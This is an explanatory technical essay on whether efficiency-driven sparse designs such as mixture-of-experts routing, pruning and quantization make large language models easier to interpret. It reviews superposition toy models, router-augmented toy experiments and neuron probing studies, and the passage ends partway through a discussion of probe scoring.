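# Do efficiency-driven sparse architectures make frontier models easier or harder to interpret?

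## Four ways to make a model cheaper, and what it means to interpret one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain which parts of a neural network respond to which properties of the input, and how those parts combine to produce an output. Large language models are hard to interpret because they contain billions or trillions of learned numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights to predict text well, whether or not a person could follow the result. Developers have also changed the design of these models to make them cheaper to run. Most leading models now use only a small share of their weights on any one word, and many store the weights at very low precision.

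Making a model sparse could make it easier or harder to interpret, depending on how the model divides its work. A researcher has fewer places to look if the model handles each job with a few identifiable parts, and more if it spreads each job over many small parts that also do other things.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token separately. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write this as

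$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. Because every block only adds, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of separate parts, at least approximately, and many interpretability methods depend on that.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward network. In the common SwiGLU design, the network takes an input vector $x$ and computes

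$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x, \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}h$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Each entry of $h$ is a neuron. Its reading side is the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that determine when it is active, and its writing side is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ that it adds to the residual stream. A dense model uses all of these weights for every token.

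### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ smaller ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A router, which is a learned linear map, turns the residual stream into one score per expert. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k selection), converts their scores into positive weights $g_i$, for instance with a softmax, and sets $g_i = 0$ for all the others. Its output is

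$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. An expert with $g_i = 0$ contributes nothing, so the computer never has to run it. The ratio $k/N$ is the routing sparsity, and a smaller ratio means sparser routing.

Many designs add one or two shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their outputs to the sum above. Designers usually include shared experts because some knowledge is useful on almost every token, and without them each routed expert would need its own copy. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large Korean model, gives knowledge sharing as one motive. Because shared experts run on every token, part of the layer to be interpreted stays dense.

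An MoE layer might have 128 experts with 8 active per token, as in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that interpretability researchers often study. If the residual stream has 2,048 entries and each expert has 768 neurons, an expert consists of three 2,048-by-768 matrices, or about 4.7 million weights, and the whole layer holds about 604 million. One token uses 8 experts, which hold about 38 million weights, or 6.25 percent of the layer. Each weight used takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token, so the token takes about 75 million operations, a sixteenth of the 1.2 billion needed to run every expert.

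Routing does not reduce memory use in the same way. The next token may need any of the 128 experts, so all 604 million weights have to stay in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 1.2 gigabytes, and 48 such layers take up about 58 gigabytes. A server that handles many tokens at once will also use nearly all of the experts at every step. If routing were random, a batch of 100 tokens would leave on average only 0.2 of the 128 experts unused.

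Sparse routing also needs a mechanism to keep the experts evenly busy. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster and then scores higher still, until a few experts do most of the work. The traditional remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term in the training objective. In the version that William Fedus and colleagues used for the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, it is

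$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With a perfectly even load the term equals $\alpha$. If one expert takes everything, it approaches $\alpha N$.

Some newer models balance the load without an extra loss. They add a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes separate biases for text and image tokens. The biases affect only which experts the layer selects, and the original scores still set the weights $g_i$. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a method called Quantile Balancing. According to *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026),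 this method derives the bias updates from quantiles of the margins between routing scores.

Balancing is done for the hardware, but it limits how narrowly an expert can specialize. In the worked example, an even load means that each expert processes 6.25 percent of all tokens. If chemistry made up one percent of the text, an expert that handled only chemistry would fall far short of that share, and the balancing mechanism would push unrelated tokens towards it. Sparser routing loosens this limit. With 16 of 896 experts active, each expert's share falls to 1.8 percent.

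### Pruning, quantization and activation sparsity

Pruning, usually done after training, sets weights to zero or removes whole parts, such as neurons, attention heads, layers or experts. It saves memory when the storage format can omit the zeros, and computation when the hardware can skip them. Scattered zeros rarely speed up a graphics processor by much, while removing whole parts does. Pruning removes a weight for every input, whereas an expert that the router skips on one token may run on the next. The effect of pruning on a model's interpretability may therefore depend on how developers choose which weights to remove.

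Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits. In the 16-bit format BF16, each weight takes two bytes. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's newest model take up about 5.6 terabytes in that format and about 1.4 terabytes at four bits, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Smaller weights also move faster between memory and processor, and this transfer often limits the speed of text generation.

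Quantization is compression, but not sparsity in the strict sense. Except for a few weights that may round to zero as a side effect, every weight still takes part in the same computations, with a coarser value. There is no obvious reason why this should confine a computation to fewer parts. The concern for interpretability is that rounding might disturb the features a researcher has already found, or make an explanation of the original model wrong for the compressed model that people use.

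Activation sparsity means that most neurons are zero or near zero on any one token. If a neuron is exactly zero, the computer can skip its column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and if a fast predictor can identify the zero neurons in advance, it can skip the matching rows of the other matrices too. The older ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so it produces many exact zeros. For an input of −5, Swish instead returns about −0.03, which is small but still requires the multiplication. The newest models mostly no longer skip computation this way inside the expert. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* specifies SwiGLU, and Kimi K3 uses another smooth function.

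An MoE layer can be seen as activation sparsity in blocks, since all the neurons of an unselected expert are off together. Neurons in a ReLU network switch on or off individually, but an MoE router switches thousands at once, so a neuron irrelevant to the current token may run because it is in the same expert as a relevant one.

### How sparse the leading models are

The best figures come from developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download in November 2026. 问舟 reported that it ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that scores models on real users' sessions. Moonshot's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the expert counts below come from the K3 model card.

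| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Active routed experts | Routing sparsity | Shared experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 896 | 16 | 0.018 | 2 | Kimi |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion on input (1.4%), 16 billion on output (2.9%) | 384 | 6 | 0.016 | 1 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion (4.8%) | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 1 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

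The active share of parameters is larger than the routing sparsity in most of these rows because attention, the shared experts and the embedding tables do not go through the router. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two active counts because most tokens of a prompt skip nearly all the computation in the upper half of the network. It also has 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory called Engram, which the main count excludes. The entries a token retrieves depend only on the input text, so they should be easier to trace than a routing decision, but how the network then uses them may not be.

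Developers have mostly grown their models by adding experts. A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, with the same 33 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro, 49 billion of them active. *DeepSeek V4* attributes all of the growth from V3's 671 billion parameters to more and wider experts. The share of active parameters has not always fallen, though. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters out of one trillion, or 3.2 percent, slightly less than K3's share. Moonshot made K3's routing sparser, and Kimi's launch announcement credits that change, along with other changes to architecture, data and training, with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2.

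Low-bit formats are now used during training as well as after it. K3 stores its weights in MXFP4, a four-bit format in which small blocks of weights share a scale, and its activations in the eight-bit MXFP8. Moonshot trained it with this rounding in place from supervised fine-tuning onwards, the first stage after general pretraining. V4-Pro combines eight-bit weights with four-bit experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps its cache of earlier tokens in four bits. It is harder to compare such models before and after rounding, because the finished model has no full-precision version that went through the same training.

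Less information is available about the largest Qwen models. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), a news report, lists Qwen 3.8 Max among Chinese models above two trillion parameters but gives no expert counts. OpenAI's older open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and runs four of them, a routing sparsity of 0.125.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts, expert counts or number formats for their flagship Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Google has described Gemini models as mixtures of experts (MoEs), and Claude and GPT models probably use similar designs, given the cost advantage. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all MoEs.

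Interpretability researchers mostly work on smaller and less sparse models than these. The six that Ye and colleagues studied have 7 to 106 billion parameters and 32 to 128 experts per layer. Herbst and colleagues compared MoE models with routing sparsity from 0.25, in Mixtral-8x7B, to about 0.06, in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kimi K3, at 0.018, is more than three times as sparse as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Any conclusion about frontier models therefore requires some extrapolation, and any conclusion about closed ones also requires guessing how they are designed.

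### What it means to interpret a model

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. An example might be that a token is inside a quotation. It would be most convenient for researchers if every feature had its own neuron. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. Many neurons in dense models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little from knowing that one of them is active.

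The leading explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more at nearly right angles. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere, so reading one picks up a little of many others. Interference stays low as long as the features seldom occur together, and most features of text are rare. Routing might change how much superposition occurs, because an expert that processes only part of the text may have fewer features to store, but it also has fewer neurons to store them in. Researchers can use toy models to measure which effect is stronger.

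The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It converts an activation vector $a$ into a much longer vector $f$ and then rebuilds $a$ from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the basic version, training minimizes $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second keeps few entries of $f$ active, so each entry tends to settle on one recurring direction, a candidate feature. Herbst and colleagues point out that SAEs need large datasets and a separate training run for every layer, and that other researchers have documented several limitations. Much of the practical interest in MoE models comes from these drawbacks. If experts were readable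 as they stand, a researcher could label them directly, without the auxiliary network.

Features alone do not explain a model's behaviour, so researchers also look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connected model parts that is enough to carry out a given behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still carries out the behaviour.

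People who call one architecture easier to interpret than another may have any of three tests in mind. One is whether its units are cleaner, meaning that single neurons match single concepts more closely. To measure this, a researcher picks a concept, such as "this token is a verb", and compares how well one neuron detects it with how well sixty-four neurons detect it together. If the single neuron does nearly as well, the concept has a neuron of its own. This is fairly easy to measure, but it covers only the concepts the researcher thought to include.

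Another test is whether circuits are smaller, meaning that a given behaviour needs fewer neurons, experts or connections. Clean units do not guarantee small circuits. Kimi K3 has 92 MoE layers and runs 16 routed experts in each, so one token passes through 1,472 routed experts. Even if each expert's job could be described in one line, a full account of how the model processes that token could run to 1,472 lines, not counting attention and the shared experts.

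The most demanding test is whether explanations predict behaviour. Someone writes a description of a unit, and a second person or model predicts from that description alone which new texts will activate the unit. A stricter version is to predict the effect of an intervention, such as what the model will get wrong if the unit is removed. A plausible description can still fail, typically because whoever wrote it looked only at the examples where the unit was most active.

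A computation is localized if a few identifiable parts perform it, and fragmented if it is spread over many parts that each do other things as well. Which label fits depends on the unit we count. Suppose a model closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, with 300 neurons that all belong to one expert. The computation looks rather fragmented if we count neurons, but it is localized if we count experts. Top-k selection makes it harder to choose a unit, because a token's output is always a weighted sum over several experts. With 8 of 128 experts active, a single layer has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, and it is not obvious in advance whether the individual expert, the combination or the sequence of experts across layers will have a function we can describe.

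### The hope that modular models would be readable

The idea that MoE models might be readable by design predates most of the evidence for it. Herbst and colleagues trace it to a belief that architectural sparsity lowers the pressure towards superposition and so leads to cleaner, more modular representations. They find the idea in the 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues and in a 2025 survey of open problems in interpretability by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, among others.

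A simpler argument is that the router leaves a record of which experts ran on each token, and a dense model has no comparable record. For some tasks, that record might be enough to give a good sense of what the model is doing, even if the inside of each expert stayed obscure. If so, someone who doubts that dense models can ever be interpreted might prefer that the field build its most capable systems on an architecture that is more likely to be interpretable.

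In hindsight, some of the early objections were better than others. One was that the question had little practical interest, because MoE models use memory inefficiently and anyone short of memory would do better with a dense model. The premise is correct, as the worked example shows, but the largest developers care more about computation and adopted the architecture anyway.

The objection about size has held up better. Early MoE models had perhaps ten to a hundred experts per layer, each with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and researchers at the time could not fully explain even GPT-2 small, a dense model from 2019. Splitting a huge network into a hundred pieces does not help much if each piece is still too large to understand. Newer models have more experts, but those experts are not tiny. Each expert in Kimi K3 has 3,072 neurons, the same number as one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small,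 and K3 has more than 82,000 routed experts.

Another objection was that the argument for MoE would also apply to attention, which transformers already split into many parallel heads. One could have predicted on the same grounds that each head would take on a recognizable job. Researchers found some such jobs, but the split did not make attention readable in general. Anyone who expects more from experts needs to explain why they would be different. The best explanation is probably the router. Every attention head runs on every token, while an expert runs only on the tokens the router sends to it, and that selection is a clue to the expert's function.

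The most basic objection is that training does not reward an expert for having a job that a person could describe. Gradient descent, the procedure that sets the weights, reduces whatever quantity the developers chose, which in an MoE model is prediction error, sometimes with a load-balancing term. If experts are readable, that is a by-product. Researchers who have studied them disagree about whether they are. Ye and colleagues, including Sharkey himself, consider the idea of a committee of specialists largely refuted and describe individual experts as polysemantic. Herbst and colleagues agree that experts do not divide the work by broad subject, but maintain that they do specialize, in tasks as narrow as closing a bracket in LaTeX.

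## Toy models of superposition under sparse routing

It is hard to tell whether routing reduces superposition in a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. Some researchers have therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose, so they can read from the weights how the network stores each one.

### The original toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of numbers into a smaller space and then recover it. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, and each entry stands for one feature. An entry is zero with probability $S$, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

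$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

where $h$ has only $m$ entries, fewer than $n$. Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction in the hidden space that the network assigns to feature $i$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, a number the researchers set.

Without the ReLU, such a network can at best keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, how many features it stores, and how it arranges them, depends on $S$. Elhage and colleagues give an example with five features and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all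 five, arranged as a pentagon.

A case with two equally important features and one hidden dimension shows why. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, with $W = [1, 0]$, or it can point them in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. With the second choice, the input (0.8, 0) gives $h = 0.8$ and a reconstruction of (0.8, −0.8) before the ReLU. The ReLU removes the negative interference and returns (0.8, 0), which is correct. But if the input is (0.8, 0.5), $h$ is 0.3 and the network returns (0.3, 0).

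Storing two features in opposite directions therefore causes errors only when both are active at once. If each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected squared error is $p^2/3$. Dropping one feature instead gives an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$, even if the network always outputs that feature's average value. Sharing the dimension has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. Its error is about a nineteenth of the error from dropping a feature when each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, but four times as large when both are always active.

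Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of an extra feature. Depending on these two properties, the trained networks did not represent the feature, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension. The shifts between these outcomes were abrupt, and the researchers call them phase changes.

They also found that a network's features are more likely to overlap if those features seldom occur together. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) extends this argument from directions to whole experts to explain why a router might send unrelated topics to the same expert.

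### Sparse features are not sparse networks

Feature sparsity is a property of the data, since most features of text are absent from most tokens. Routing sparsity is a property of the network, which developers set by choosing what share of the experts run. The result that sparser features lead to more superposition therefore does not imply that sparser networks have more superposition.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that MoE models would have less superposition than dense models. A dense network computes every neuron even when the input has nothing to do with it, so it is efficient for one neuron to represent several rare features. An MoE model can have many more neurons for the same computation, which makes it more efficient to give each feature its own neuron. They were unsure how large the reduction would be, since neurons in the same expert still have to switch on together.

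### Adding a router

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea by turning the toy model into an MoE. Their version has $N$ experts, and each expert $e$ is a small copy of the original network with its own weights and $m$ hidden dimensions:

$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad x'^e = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^{\top}h^e + b^e\big)$$

Top-$k$ routing works as in a language model, with the weights of the selected experts rescaled to add up to one. The loss is again the reconstruction error. The main comparison used no load-balancing loss.

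To measure superposition they took over a quantity from Elhage and colleagues, the dimensionality of a feature, and applied it within each expert:

$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i^e \cdot W_j^e)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i^e$ is $W_i^e$ scaled to length one. The numerator is about 1 if the expert stores feature $i$ and about 0 if it does not. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including $i$ itself, point along feature $i$'s direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$, and one that the expert does not store has $D_i = 0$. When a network packs its features efficiently, the $D_i$ values add up to its number of hidden dimensions.

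Their other measure is the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{N} p_e \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

The squared norm $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the expert's squared weights and approximates the number of features it stores, and $p_e$ describes how much the model uses that expert. A value above one means superposition.

### Four features in two dimensions

A case with four equally important features and two hidden dimensions is small enough to do by hand. A dense network can store the features as two opposite pairs:

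$$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = (-1, 0), \quad W_3 = (0, 1), \quad W_4 = (0, -1)$$

Each feature shares its line with one other, so $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The four values add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and there are two features per dimension.

The network can also be split into two experts with one dimension each, only one of which runs per input. Expert A has weights $[1, -1, 0, 0]$ and expert B has $[0, 0, 1, -1]$. The router picks A if $x_1 + x_2$ is larger than $x_3 + x_4$, and B otherwise. Features 1 and 2 have $D_i = 1/2$ in A and 0 in B, while features 3 and 4 have 0 in A and 1/2 in B. There are still two features per dimension, so splitting the network has not reduced superposition.

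The MoE cannot reconstruct some inputs that the dense network can. For the input (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0), in which features 1 and 3 are both active, the dense network computes $h = (0.8, 0.5)$ and recovers the input exactly. The MoE sends the same input to expert A, which returns (0.8, 0, 0, 0). Feature 3 is lost because the expert that stores it did not run.

The experts could instead store one feature each, A with $[1, 0, 0, 0]$ and B with $[0, 0, 1, 0]$. Both features then have $D_i = 1$, but the model no longer stores features 2 and 4. With each feature active on 5 percent of inputs, the three arrangements compare as follows.

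| Arrangement | Features stored | $D_i$ of stored features | Features per dimension | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, two opposite pairs | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0017 |
| Two experts, one pair each | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | about 0.0033 |
| Two experts, one feature each | 2 | 1 | 1 | about 0.03 |

Running both experts would recover feature 3. However, the router's weights add up to one, so weighting both equally would halve each expert's output unless training made the experts' own weights larger to compensate.

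### What the experiments found

Chaudhari and colleagues first compared a dense network with six hidden dimensions to an MoE with three experts of two dimensions each, which ran one expert per input. Both received 20 features of decreasing importance, each active on 10 percent of inputs. The two networks stored roughly the same number of features at similar strength, but the MoE had far less interference. When only one expert runs, features in different experts never enter the same hidden vector, so only features within the same expert can interfere.

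The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network kept all 20 dimensions together, while the MoEs split them into 4 experts of 5 dimensions (1 active), 10 experts of 2 dimensions (2 active), or 20 experts of 1 dimension (5 active). The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the MoEs had fewer as the number of experts rose. The dense network also had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, and this gap shrank with more experts.

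Chaudhari and colleagues call this difference negligible and conclude that MoEs store the same number of features more cleanly. The claim that the number is the same is hard to reconcile with their own measure. If two networks have the same total number of dimensions and use their experts evenly, the one with fewer features per dimension stores fewer features. The MoE probably stores features more cleanly in part because it drops some, as in the last row of the table, which would also explain its higher loss.

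It is also unclear whether routing sparsity caused the fall. The three MoEs all ran between 20 and 25 percent of their experts, so the ratio hardly changed, while the experts became more numerous and narrower. Narrowness alone limits superposition, since a one-dimensional expert has only two directions and can usefully store at most two features. The measure is also ambiguous. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the model uses an expert and as the expert's average rescaled weight. These agree when one expert runs but differ by a factor of $k$ when several do, so the levels for the 10-expert and 20-expert models are less certain. This ambiguity does not affect the 4-expert model, which also had fewer features per dimension than the dense network.

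Comparing an MoE with a dense model of equal total size puts the MoE at a disadvantage. Elhage and colleagues made their prediction for models that use equal computation, in which case the MoE has more neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their experiments on phase changes, where they kept each expert the same size and added more experts, but always ran only one. These networks had two or three features and one or two hidden dimensions per expert. The dense versions showed the abrupt boundaries that Elhage and colleagues had found. With two or more experts, these boundaries mostly disappeared, and the way a network stored the last feature changed more gradually with that feature's sparsity and importance. Most experts also had less superposition than the dense network, and in the two-expert models one expert tended to specialize in the most important feature.

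This is better evidence that sparser routing itself helps, though it comes from networks with at most three features. The gradual transitions are a mixed result for interpretability. Elhage and colleagues had found abrupt transitions encouraging because they suggested that some conditions might remove superposition completely. At feature sparsities from about 0.48 to 0.7, neighbouring settings in the MoEs also produced a mixture of clean storage, superposition and neglect. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that treating an MoE as a collection of dense models is misleading.

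### Clean experts and unclear routing

A cleanly organized expert is of limited use to a researcher who cannot tell when it will run. Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialized if it stores certain features with little superposition and the router sends it the inputs that contain them. In one test, they trained three identical models, each with two features and three one-dimensional experts, from different starting weights. The worst model sent every input to one expert and had a loss of 0.08. The best, with a loss of 0.025, used one expert when only feature 1 was active, another when only feature 2 was active, and the third when both were, so the third expert handled a combination of features rather than a single one.

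They then trained 100 models with 100 features and ten experts each, for a total of 1,000 experts. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of these stored no feature cleanly, and 387 stored exactly one. The experts with one clean feature ran on 9.6 percent of inputs overall, but on 67 percent of inputs where that feature was the only one active and 17.9 percent where it was active alongside others.

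The last figure seems the most relevant to language models, where a token usually has many features at once. Even when the input contained the feature the expert stored, the expert was idle about 82 percent of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues improved on this by initializing the router with a separate set of features for each expert. The expert then always ran when its one clean feature appeared alone, but only 23.9 percent of the time when other features were present too.

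The paper also includes a construction that removes superposition entirely. If at most $a$ features are ever active at once, a model can have a separate expert for every possible set of $a$ features, and each expert needs only $a$ dimensions. For 100 features with at most five active, this takes about 75 million experts. Each expert would represent its features without superposition, but the model's handling of any one feature would be split across about 3.8 million experts.

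### How far the toy results reach

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" in a weaker sense than most researchers who study neurons. In their background section they define it as a feature lining up with a single neuron, but they measure only whether features interfere. For example, an expert could store two features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so both features have $D_i = 1$, yet each hidden entry responds to both features. The toy experts have no activation function in the hidden layer, so nothing in the design favours one feature per entry. Real experts do have one, which may encourage features to line up with neurons.

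The toy models also only store and recover their inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a dense toy network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, showing that such a network can compute with features in superposition. That kind of superposition matters more in a language model, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not test whether routing changes it. Their features also occur independently of each other, unlike those of text. It is unclear how load balancing affects their results, because a caption mentions a balancing loss in the phase-change experiments but the limitations section lists none. They acknowledge that their methods do not extend naturally to large models.

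A follow-up, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026), used small language models instead. The researchers trained a dense model and an MoE, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on about a billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. They compared the two with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that rebuilds the activations of both models from one list of features. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 that belonged mainly to the MoE, which they take as a sign that the MoE is more specialized. However, the MoE's own features were active more often than the shared ones, whereas one would expect narrowly specialized features to be active less often, and the researchers had not yet checked what any of the features meant. They also analysed only the output of the third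 layer, so the counts do not show how clean the individual experts are. Herbst and colleagues tested the earlier toy result on neurons inside the experts of released models.

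## Probing neurons in released mixture-of-experts and dense models

In a released model, researchers cannot choose the features, so they test for one concept at a time and measure how few neurons are enough to detect it.

### How k-sparse probing works

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced k-sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and a k-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons.

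The researcher collects tokens, labels each one $y = 1$ if the concept is present and $y = 0$ if not, and records the neuron activations $h$ while the model reads them. For each neuron $j$, the researcher computes how far its average activation differs between the two groups:

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

A logistic regression on the $k$ neurons with the largest differences learns a weight for each neuron and a threshold. The researcher then scores this probe on tokens that were not used to train it.

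The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags). Suppose a probe for verbs flags 100 tokens, 90 of them correctly, in a test set with 120 verbs. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82.

A high score at $k = 1$ suggests a dedicated neuron, and a score that climbs as $k$ grows suggests superposition. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that the score can also climb without superposition. A model might detect athletes with a separate neuron for each sport, each responding only to athletes in that sport, and a probe for "athlete" would need all of these neurons.

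A high score at $k = 1$ can also mislead, because a probe can only reveal whether a neuron confuses a feature with the negative examples that the researcher included. Gurnee and colleagues probed small dense models for phrases such as "social security" and found many single neurons that detected a phrase almost perfectly. Over a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for research paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

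### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues applied the method to six MoE and six dense models. They used 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 code concepts and 10 surface properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept.

They trained probes with $k$ from 1 to 64 in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoEs, using three quarters of the tokens, and tested them on the rest. Each expert's probes used only the tokens routed to that expert. For each concept and $k$, they reported the best layer, judging each MoE layer by its best expert.

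They paired models by active parameters, for example OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, and Mixtral-8x7B with pythia-12b. In each pair, the MoE scored higher on nearly every concept and in all four categories. The gap was widest at $k = 1$, where the experts often had near-perfect scores.

Herbst and colleagues plot these averages without tabulating them, on an axis marked from 0.80 to 1.00. A probe that flags every token would score 0.67 on balanced data, so single neurons in the dense models also carry a good deal of information about these concepts and differ from those in the mixture-of-experts models only in degree.

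Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B to check whether the MoEs benefit simply from more total parameters. The two models are similar in total size, but OLMo-7B is dense and uses about seven times as many parameters per token. OLMoE still scored higher, in a plot with an axis marked from 0.80 to 0.95. They take this as strong evidence that sparse routing, rather than raw capacity, is the main cause of the MoEs' higher scores.

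Herbst and colleagues also found that neurons were less polysemantic in MoEs with sparser routing. Mixtral, with a routing sparsity of 0.25, beat its dense counterpart but scored noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routing sparsity is about 0.06 (lower is sparser). The plot's axis starts at 0.90, so the MoEs' scores differ by less than about 0.1. In an earlier preprint, they called the lower polysemanticity a direct result of architectural sparsity. In the conference version, they more cautiously describe sparsity as a better explanation than total parameter count alone. They then labeled whole experts in plain language, which depends on separate evidence.

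### What the router has already done

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router coarsely filters tokens before they reach an expert's probe. They chose this design to measure the expert in its own setting, and they do not correct for the filtering.

Suppose a neuron responds to both LaTeX superscripts and German nouns. In a dense model probed for superscripts, the nouns would count as errors if the sample contained any. In an MoE, the router might send the nouns to other experts, so the same neuron would appear to respond only to superscripts. This would make the model easier to interpret, since the neuron would never run on those nouns. But part of the neuron's apparent selectivity would come from routing, which dense models lack. A fairer test would probe OLMo-7B on only the tokens that OLMoE's router sends to one expert.

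The comparison has other problems that Herbst and colleagues do not discuss, though they follow from the paper's description of the method. One is that filtering discards the examples of a concept that were routed to other experts. If an expert receives 30 percent of all verbs and one of its neurons detects those without error, the neuron's F1 score is 1. Measured over all verbs, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 score is 0.46.

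An appendix plot shows how many experts in a layer score within 95 percent of the best one, on a scale that runs to about 40 experts for OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. A concept can therefore be localized to one neuron inside an expert and still be spread across experts in the layer.

Filtering also changes the class balance. If a share $p$ of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that flags every token scores

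$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

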